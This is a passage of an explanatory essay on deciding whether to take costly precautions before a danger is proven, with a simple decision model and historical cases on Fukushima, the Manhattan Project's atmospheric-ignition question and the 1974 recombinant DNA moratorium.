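# Historical cases of timing a costly precaution before danger was proven

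## Deciding on a precaution before danger is proven

In July 2008, managers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had an estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike their Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) describes how they put protective works on hold and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the earthquake forecast behind the estimate. In March 2011, with the works still unbuilt, a tsunami flooded the plant and three of its reactors melted down.

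Many organisations have to decide whether to take a costly precaution before a danger is proven. A laboratory may have to decide whether to halt a line of experiments, a government whether to ban a useful chemical or vaccinate a whole population, and a company whether to hold back a product. The expense of acting is certain, but the size of the risk from waiting is disputed. Collecting more evidence would help, but it takes time, and the harm may come first.

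A *costly precaution* is a pause, restriction or protective work whose price someone pays for certain, against a harm that may never come. *Ambiguous evidence* is evidence on which competent people, seeing the same facts, still disagree about whether the danger is real. TEPCO's tsunami engineers testified that they expected further study to confirm the need for defences. Sakae Muto, the executive who ordered the study, told a court that he thought the data behind the estimate had low credibility, as The Japan Times (2018) reported. (Okuyama doubts that this was a disagreement among equals, since the managers who overruled the engineers were not tsunami specialists.)

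An organisation *acts too early* if it takes a costly precaution against a danger that turns out to be absent or small. It *acts too late* if it waits until the harm has happened or nobody can prevent it any longer. Both terms describe the outcome, not whether the decision was a good one when people made it.

### Acting now or waiting to learn

The simplest way to decide is to compare the cost of the precaution with the expected loss without it. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody has guarded against it, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C.

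Suppose the probability of danger p is 0.1, the loss L is 1000 and the cost of the precaution C is 20, with L and C in the same units. The expected loss is 100, five times the cost, so the organisation should act. In nine cases out of ten it will then have acted too early, so a good policy can produce mostly false alarms.

The comparison is valid only if L includes everyone's losses. A company that expects to bear 15% of the damage weighs an expected loss of 15 against a cost of 20, and will reject a precaution that is clearly worthwhile for everyone together. After Fukushima, the Japanese state had to give TEPCO about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance, according to Justice Kanno Hiroyuki's concurring opinion in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022).

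So far the choice has been between acting and doing nothing. An organisation can also wait and find out. Call h the *risk while waiting*: the probability, if the danger is real, that the harm strikes or becomes unavoidable before the answer is in. Suppose that otherwise the wait reveals the truth in time. If there is no danger, the organisation pays nothing. If there is, it suffers L with probability h, and with probability 1 − h it learns in time and pays C. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

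p[hL + (1 − h)C],

which one compares with the C of acting at once. If h is 0.05, waiting costs 0.1 × (50 + 19), or 6.9, and the organisation should wait. If h is 0.3, waiting costs 0.1 × (300 + 14), or 31.4, and it should act. The table adds the case in which the study settles nothing and the organisation buys the precaution afterwards anyway.

| Choice | Expected cost if h = 0.05 | Expected cost if h = 0.3 |
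| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Act at once | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, and get an answer | 6.9 | 31.4 |
| Wait, get no answer, then act | 24.9 | 49.4 |

Waiting is cheaper than acting when (1 − p)C is greater than ph(L − C). The left side is the money saved if the danger was never there, and the right side is the extra loss if the harm arrives before the answer. In the example, 18 is greater than 98h when h is below about 0.18. When p is small and L is much larger than C, the threshold for h is close to C divided by pL. If a precaution costs a fifth of the expected loss, waiting is therefore cheaper as long as the risk while waiting stays below roughly one in five.

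People can sometimes estimate h. According to the Supreme Court of Japan, a Japanese government committee estimated in 2002 that there was around a 20% chance of a large tsunami earthquake somewhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench within 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7% a year, or a little over 2% during a three-year study, and the risk off Fukushima alone was smaller. At that rate a short wait seems to carry little risk, provided that the formula's assumptions hold. Three of those assumptions matter here, and each fails in at least one of the historical cases.

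Waiting helps only if it produces an answer. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline of the company's tsunami work, lists the study that the company requested in 2008 as still under consideration in 2011. An organisation in that position has run the risk and still has to decide. In the worked example, even with h at only 0.05, a wait that produces no answer comes to 24.9, which is worse than acting on the first day. A second round of study would add more risk.

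The precaution must also still work if it is taken only after the danger is proven. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the Tokyo District Court found that making the main buildings and equipment at Fukushima watertight would have taken about two years. A conclusive study published one year before the tsunami would have come too late for this work. The problem is harder with chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they stay in the atmosphere for decades and a ban does not remove the gas that people have already released.

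The rule also works only if L is finite. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb had to ask whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. If that loss is treated as infinite, pL exceeds every possible C whenever p is above zero, so the rule requires every precaution against every conceivable catastrophe. People who face such a case end up arguing instead about how large p is and how small it must be for them to accept the risk.

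Decision-makers can often take a cheaper or partial measure first and delay the full measure until there is better evidence. This is called a *staged precaution*. If a partial measure lowers h from 0.3 to 0.05 in the worked example, the cost of waiting falls from 31.4 to 6.9. Taking the partial measure and waiting is then better than taking the full measure immediately, as long as the partial measure costs less than 13.1. A *moratorium*, an agreed temporary halt to a defined class of work, can serve the same purpose. Researchers who stop the risky experiments while they study the risk bring h close to zero, but their results are delayed.

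### Choices that nobody can reverse

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, starting with irreversible decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when people will later learn more about what it is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages, and ignore what they could learn later, will make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

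An invented example shows the mechanism. A road brings a benefit of 10 if work starts now and 9 if it starts next year. The forest in its path is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16, and everyone will know which by next year. Because the forest is worth 8 on average, a planner who considers only averages would build now, for an expected net gain of 2. A planner who waits will build only if the forest proves worthless, gaining 9 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 4.5.

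*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a business should commit to an investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. For the road, waiting costs 1 and the information is worth 3.5, because half the time it lets the planner avoid a loss of 7. Economists call that 3.5 the quasi-option value, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes it from the option value in the investment literature, which is the net gain from waiting, or 2.5 for the road.

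The argument for keeping options open can favour either waiting or acting, because either choice can be irreversible. Money spent on a seawall can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but a meltdown can't be undone either, which favours building the wall. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) weighs the risk of having to cut emissions in a hurry if the worst happens against the risk of sinking money into an over-cautious climate policy. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Advice to keep one's options open is therefore incomplete until someone has worked out which mistake would be harder to correct.

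The precautionary principle favors preventing the damage. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments agreed in 1992 that when serious or irreversible harm to the environment threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective" measures. This is a weaker requirement than the principle's reputation suggests, because comparing pL with C never required certainty and the words "cost-effective" mean that C still counts. The principle gives no guidance on how much evidence is enough or when a short wait would be better than immediate action.

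Stronger versions of the precautionary principle would bar an activity until its backers have shown that it is safe. The standard objection is that precautions carry risks of their own. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal, a vaccine can injure some of the people who take it, and a halt to medical research delays any cures the research would have found. Applied consistently, the strong version would often forbid both an activity and the precaution against it, since nobody has shown either to be safe.

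That objection seems decisive against the strong version but much less so against the Rio wording. The pL rule can account for it by including the harm a precaution does in C. If the precaution in the worked example carried an expected harm of 90 in addition to its price of 20, C would be 110, which exceeds the expected loss of 100, so the precaution would no longer be worth taking.

### The cases and the questions

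Five historical decisions show how people have handled these quantities. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, calculated whether the first explosion could ignite the air. Biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. Governments began to restrict chlorofluorocarbons while scientists were still arguing about the damage to the ozone layer. TEPCO waited for its study. In 1976 the American government vaccinated tens of millions of people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The pauses that AI companies have promised or made since 2023 are a more recent case, and their outcome is not yet known.

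The same questions apply to each:

- What did people know at the time, and who knew it? An estimate that stays inside one department cannot inform a decision that another department makes.
- What did the precaution cost, and who paid? Those who paid were often not those in danger.
- What observation, experiment or calculation could settle the matter?
- How long did it take to get that answer? The longer the wait, the larger h becomes.
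- Was the decision sound on the evidence of the day?

Knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge a decision on the evidence available at the time. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) argues that better practice would have prevented the accident, but concedes that warning signs are much easier to spot afterwards. In 2022, Justice Kanno warned against holding the state liable for not requiring a protective measure that hardly anyone had discussed before the accident.

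People can still disagree about whether a precaution was warranted after the outcome is known. The Tokyo District Court condemned the "extreme irrationality" of TEPCO's 2008 delay, as The Asahi Shimbun reported. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling and held that the tsunami was "not foreseeable", according to Nuclear Engineering International. Both courts considered the same government forecast and 15.7-metre estimate.

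The five historical cases are useful because their participants left records of what they believed and why, and because enough time has passed to see how the danger turned out. They also vary. In some the precaution came early, in one it came too late, and in one the feared harm never appeared. But all five are famous, so they are not a random sample. A fair count of how often early action is worthwhile would have to include the many forgotten warnings about harms that never occurred.

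## The Manhattan Project and the risk of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of American physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world and kill everyone. They calculated that it could not. The work went on, and the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert, on 16 July 1945.

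The costly precaution would have been to stop the project, or at least postpone the test. This danger led nobody in charge to do either, so the case for going ahead depended on how good the calculation was.

### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, organised a summer study at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1942. Its members quickly concluded that a fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, would work in principle given enough uranium or plutonium. According to Physics Today's *Hans in War and Peace*, they spent much of their time on a different weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would trigger fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller, a member of the group, then asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen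 in the air.

Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview, which Horgan reproduces in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer thought igniting the atmosphere was "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to fuse and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought this persuaded Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer after he returned from seeing Compton. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) gives much the same account and says the runaway reaction had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were so conservative.

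The people who saw the calculation seem to have disagreed only briefly, but the project returned to the question at Los Alamos. Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an internal report in 1943, which seems to have remained unpublished.

People usually cite Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, so nobody can have relied on it in July 1945. Some retellings wrongly place it six months before the test. The report probably follows the wartime reasoning, but it is uncertain how complete that reasoning was by the day of the test.

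In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that he saw "not the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test in July, because the physicists' conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to draw this contrast. Still, he had raised the problem himself, and he was admitting that the case for safety had been weaker in July.

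### Heating against cooling

The physicists feared that nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse, as hydrogen nuclei do in the Sun, and release energy. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse at an appreciable rate only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires extremely hot gas. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter from the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory (Batzel, 1975), gives the energy two nitrogen nuclei need to get close enough as about 8.6 million electronvolts (MeV). Physicists also use this unit for such high temperatures, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the bombs of the day heated the surrounding air to about one million degrees.

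When two nuclei fuse, the products fly off and heat their neighbours, which can cause more fusion. But the hot air also cools, because its nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and an electron gives off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects it. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes without heating the next layer. A reaction can therefore spread only if fusion supplies heat faster than radiation removes it. Radiation readily escapes from a small pocket of hot air or water, but the Sun can keep its reaction going, Bethe explained, because radiation has great difficulty escaping from its interior.

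The heating rate for each nitrogen nucleus is

½ n⟨σv⟩Q,

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another for fusion, v is the speed at which they approach, and Q is the energy that each fusion releases. The angle brackets mean an average over all the collisions, and the ½ avoids counting each collision twice. Dividing the cooling rate by this heating rate gives what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the safety factor. Above 1, the air cools down and the reaction dies.

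The largest unknown in 1946 was σ, because nobody had measured it for two nitrogen nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They set σ at about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), roughly the full geometric size of the nuclei, as if every collision with enough energy ended in fusion. Physicists who had fired neutrons and alpha particles (helium nuclei) at nitrogen had measured peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. For Q they used 17.7 MeV in every case, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle. They also assumed at first that all of this energy stayed where it was released.

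Even under these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was huge in cooler air but shrank as the temperature rose. It was smallest just above 10 MeV, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted they found this disquieting. If fusion at that temperature had been two-thirds more frequent than the maximum they assumed, the gains would have exceeded the losses.

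But a large enough volume of air would first have had to get that hot. An alpha particle from the fusion reaction travels about 57 metres through air before it stops, so a smaller hot region would lose much of its energy through its edges. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the energy from completely fissioning about 1.5 million kilograms of material, even if all that energy went into the air. The three authors thought that at most about 1% would. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and only part of it fissioned. Its yield was therefore too small by a factor of more than a million if all the energy heated the air, and by more than a hundred million if only 1% did.

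Even if a reaction had begun, another effect would have worked against it. In a large volume of hot air, escaping radiation collides with fast electrons and takes energy from them, so cooling speeds up as the hot region grows. For this reason, according to the report's abstract, even a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could not start a chain reaction in air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints part of the abstract.

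Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote LA-602 after five atomic explosions, and they were less confident on its last page than in its abstract. They allowed for a distant chance that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. They considered further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

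### Fermi's bets and Compton's threshold

Before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. Popular versions of the story usually include this detail, which makes the physicists look reckless. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, disliked the joke at first but later decided that it had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test. Bethe thought that Fermi wanted to relieve the tension. Time printed a more alarming version, in which an unnamed "distinguished scientist" offered odds of ten to one that the air would ignite. Nobody could have collected on such a bet, so the odds are not evidence of what the scientist believed.

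James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee and was among the most senior people present, watched from the base camp. His account is better evidence of lingering doubt. The flash was brighter and lasted longer than he had expected, and he wrote afterwards that his first reaction was that something had gone wrong and the atmosphere had ignited, a possibility people had been joking about a few minutes earlier.

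In 1959 *The American Weekly* published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. According to the passage that Inside Science reprints, Compton would have abandoned the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about "three in one million", but the calculated chance was slightly lower.

There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. She was reporting a conversation about events some seventeen years earlier. After another scientist repeated the figure, Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". In 1991 he added that Compton had never seen his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, and so had never stopped worrying. A calculation like the one in LA-602 also produces a ratio of losses to gains, and it is hard to see how anyone could have turned that into odds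 of three in a million. The figure has also changed in retelling, since Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe's wording became firmer over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. In 1976 he called it "simply impossible". He may have been choosing his words carefully for the senators, but his later certainty is weak evidence of how certain anyone could justifiably have been in 1945.

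### If the argument itself was wrong

Showing that ignition is impossible on certain assumptions leaves open whether the assumptions, the model and the arithmetic are right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report gives only the first probability on the right, the chance of harm if the report's argument holds. When that probability is tiny, the second half of the formula can be much larger than the first.

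Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and a reader who finds its argument solid gives it a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

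The table applies this to the bomb, using illustrative inputs. It assumes the physicists were right that ignition was impossible if their argument was sound, so the whole risk comes from the possibility of a flaw in that argument.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of ignition if it is flawed | Overall chance of ignition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
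| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 in a million |

Only the middle row exceeds the threshold that Buck attributed to Compton, so the answer depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. To estimate the first, Ord and colleagues looked at how often experts make mistakes. One statistical estimate suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though the calculations are simple and a life may be at stake. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for people who assess risks.

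Their most relevant example came from Los Alamos itself. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, with a central estimate of 5 according to Ord, but it produced 15. They had counted on energy from the lithium-6 in the fuel and treated the lithium-7 as inert, but the lithium-7 contributed more than half of the energy. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

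Ord points out that the physicists in 1954 had spent longer on their calculation and understood fusion better than those in 1942, but were still wrong by a factor of three because they had left out a reaction. He thinks people who risk the whole world should be able to show that the chance of a major calculation error is below 1%, and he doubts that the wartime physicists could have.

The comparison with Castle Bravo is limited because igniting the atmosphere would have required several errors at once, some by factors of thousands or millions. An error the size of Castle Bravo's would have wiped out the narrowest margin in LA-602, where energy losses were only 1.6 times gains, but the air would still have been more than 100,000 times too cool to reach the point where that margin applied. The bomb would also have lacked the energy to heat a large enough volume, and the growing loss to radiation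 would still have opposed any spread. It seems reasonable to give the argument a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake and also to think that very few such mistakes would have ended the world. The last row of the table corresponds to this view.

The value of having several barriers depends on how independent they were. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million, but only if their errors are unrelated. The barriers in LA-602 all came from the same few people and largely from the same nuclear theory. Bethe's 1946 article added more independent evidence from stars, which contain all the common elements of air and water at temperatures up to about 20 million degrees. If those elements reacted readily, the stars would already have consumed them. He called this evidence supplementary because astronomers' knowledge of temperatures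 inside stars was theoretical. It also does not directly show how air would behave at 100 billion degrees.

A safety argument can be flawed even when its conclusion is right. Before switching on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, physicists argued that it was safe partly because the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. After the machine had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody can observe a planet's destruction from that planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. They repaired the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues cite this case to show that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument.

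Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action, even though no one can prove beyond all possible error that dropping a pencil is safe. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel. The bomb was different because a competent physicist had proposed a mechanism by which it could.

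Later work removed the remaining doubt. In 1975 Livermore re-examined the problem using reaction rates that experimenters had since measured, deliberately inflated by large factors. Batzel reported that a simulated 375-megaton explosion, about 18,000 times the official yield of the Trinity test, set off reactions in the air that died out after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. He knew of no way to reach even a tenth of the temperature required. In 1979, 37 years after Teller raised the question, the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a fuller analysis and concluded that nothing could make the Earth's air or oceans detonate.

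### What a delay would have cost

As far as the Americans knew in 1942, stopping would have left the bomb to Germany. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer decided they had to press ahead while trying to quantify the risk. Stopping would not have removed the danger either, because, as Ord notes, a secret German programme could have triggered the same disaster if Teller had been right. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, but Oppenheimer and Compton could not count on that.

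The German leadership had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could run out of control and continue indefinitely, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect of ruling a glowing star. American and German physicists were both considering a risk to the whole world, but had no way to share their findings.

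Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the strongest reason for haste, but the war with Japan continued. Groves ordered the test for 16 July because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the United States had a working weapon. Postponement would have weakened Truman's negotiating position. It might also have prolonged the war, though historians dispute whether the bomb shortened it.

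The organisers did delay the test because of fallout, a danger they took seriously. Rain that night would have washed heavy fallout onto the surrounding area, so they moved the explosion from 4:00 to about 5:30 in the morning. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* recounts that they also had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready to evacuate local residents. They took these precautions but none against ignition, which suggests they thought the question of ignition was settled.

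Whether Compton's disputed threshold was low enough depends on what one counts as the loss. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day. Someone who counted only the living could therefore have accepted such a risk to end the war a day sooner. Ord and colleagues suggest that the loss of all future generations may be the largest part of such a catastrophe, and on that view the same risk would have justified a very long delay.

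The physicists could check their work more thoroughly without choosing between those positions. The air was in no danger until someone exploded a bomb, so for three years the American project posed almost no risk to it. During that time, theorists could study the problem while engineers built the factories. Another careful check would have taken a few physicists' time. Good theorists were scarce, but the project employed about one in every thousand Americans at its peak and could surely have spared that time.

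### Who checked, and who decided

Ord credits the physicists with taking the question seriously and putting some of their best people on it, but he criticizes the conditions in which they worked. Secrecy ruled out external review, so a calculation on which the world might depend received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The physicists wanted the bomb to work, for the sake of their country, which left them open to *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is welcome. Ord also questions whether one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough.

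He suggests two remedies compatible with secrecy. The project could have set up a *red team* to build the strongest possible case against going ahead, including the case that even a small remaining risk was too large. It could also have asked a separate team of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch, to see whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a second team reduces the risk. Suppose each team has a 1% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is one in 10,000, and the risk from a flawed argument falls by a factor of 100. But physicists with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If the second team missed half of the flaws that the first team missed, the risk would only halve.

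The charge of motivated reasoning seems weaker to me than the charge of secrecy, at least judging by LA-602, which repeatedly assumed the more dangerous case.

Teller is a mixed case because he had raised the alarm but also wanted to build the fusion bomb that it might have stopped. Outsiders who asked questions after the war got answers. In early 1946 the Nobel laureate physicist Percy Bridgman, concerned about a planned underwater test, wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bethe's article appeared the same month and LA-602 followed in August, although it is unclear whether Bridgman's letter prompted either.

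The episode came up again in August 2026 in an argument about AI. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about the speed of AI development, and warned that competition with China would lead developers to take excessive risks. As a comparison, Zhao said that Manhattan Project scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere "but chose to run a test detonation anyways". A critic replied that the physicists had ruled out the danger before the test.

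The critic is right on the main point. Bethe had done his calculation three years before the test, and Konopinski had improved on it. The feared reaction involved nitrogen, not oxygen. But the critic relied mostly on LA-602, which did not exist in July 1945. The critic also put the probability of ignition at zero, which assumes the argument could not have been wrong. Going ahead was probably a sound decision on the evidence the physicists had. They had good reasons to think the test was safe, though nobody outside the project had been able to check those reasons.

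## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them together. They usually put the joined molecule into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments. No one had fallen ill, and the biologists admitted they had little data on the danger. The halt lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, replaced it with safety rules. Unlike the Manhattan Project's physicists, who considered the danger of their work in secret and kept working, the biologists stopped publicly before they knew whether the experiments were dangerous.

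Their main worry was *Escherichia coli*, or E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and was the standard organism of molecular biology. Researchers might give it genes from a tumour virus, or genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance. The altered bacteria could then infect a laboratory worker and spread to other people, or pass the new genes to other bacteria. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, later considered the possibility that the added gene caused cancer. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) said the harm might not appear for many years, and by then the bacteria might have spread too widely to control.

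### From one cancelled experiment to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into E. coli. When she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her teacher, the virologist Robert Pollack, was alarmed enough to phone Berg. The call went badly, according to the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025).

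Berg at first thought the objection outrageous. But he asked friends and colleagues, and they doubted the experiment was a good idea. He had no hard data showing a danger, but he couldn't convince himself there was none. He later said he would have taken the risk if he had been the only person exposed, but he questioned his right to take it for the people around him. He stopped the experiment in December 1971. Mertz thought it was a very good project, but as a student she had no say.

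One laboratory's restraint was enough only while hardly anyone else could do the work. The original method needed six enzymes, and Mertz thought that probably no other laboratory had all of them. She then found a method that needed only two. By 1973, Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, had developed an even simpler method.

Boyer described it that summer at a Gordon Research Conference on DNA and related molecules. The participants were excited, but they voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the letter in *Science* and asked the Academy to set up a study committee.

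The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. By then, other scientists were asking for plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Berg was shocked that some wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

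- Type 1 meant making new plasmids that might carry antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, into bacterial strains that lacked it. It also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2 meant joining all or part of the DNA of a tumour virus, or of any other animal virus, to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

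They asked only for careful thought before anyone put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, although many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. They wanted NIH to oversee research on the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would prevent some worthwhile experiments.

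Berg later objected to the word "moratorium". In the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, he says the committee did not ask anyone to stop experiments. It asked researchers not to start the two types of experiment on its list, and other recombinant work could continue. The deferral was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them, so it could end before anyone knew how dangerous the experiments were.

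### Why the halt held

The letter had no legal force, and many scientists protested. But scientists universally observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) studied the episode for lessons on preparing for risks from AI, and examined why scientists agreed voluntarily. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that agreement was easier because the field was small. The signatories were among its most respected members, and many scientists wanted to regulate themselves before the government did. Berg's committee had also kept its list short, partly so that others would accept it.

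Grace also lists funders, but they enforced the later safety rules, not the halt itself. The halt's short duration probably helped too, although Grace does not give it as a reason. A researcher who complied in July 1974 could expect a meeting within months, and a rival who also complied would gain no ground in the meantime. It is much less clear that the same researchers would have waited five years.

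### What replaced the halt

About 150 people came to Asilomar in February 1975, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and 4 lawyers. They had to decide whether to end the moratorium, and they had little more evidence than Berg's committee had in July 1974.

The scientists were also judging their own work. Berg, Singer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained the legal consequences scientists might face if their research injured someone. According to Grace, this frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

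The organisers expected no consensus, so they had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one. A large majority supported the recommendations. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against them, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen and Boyer later criticised the process, and the author Henry Bourne used their accounts to argue that some participants had been too afraid to vote as they wished.

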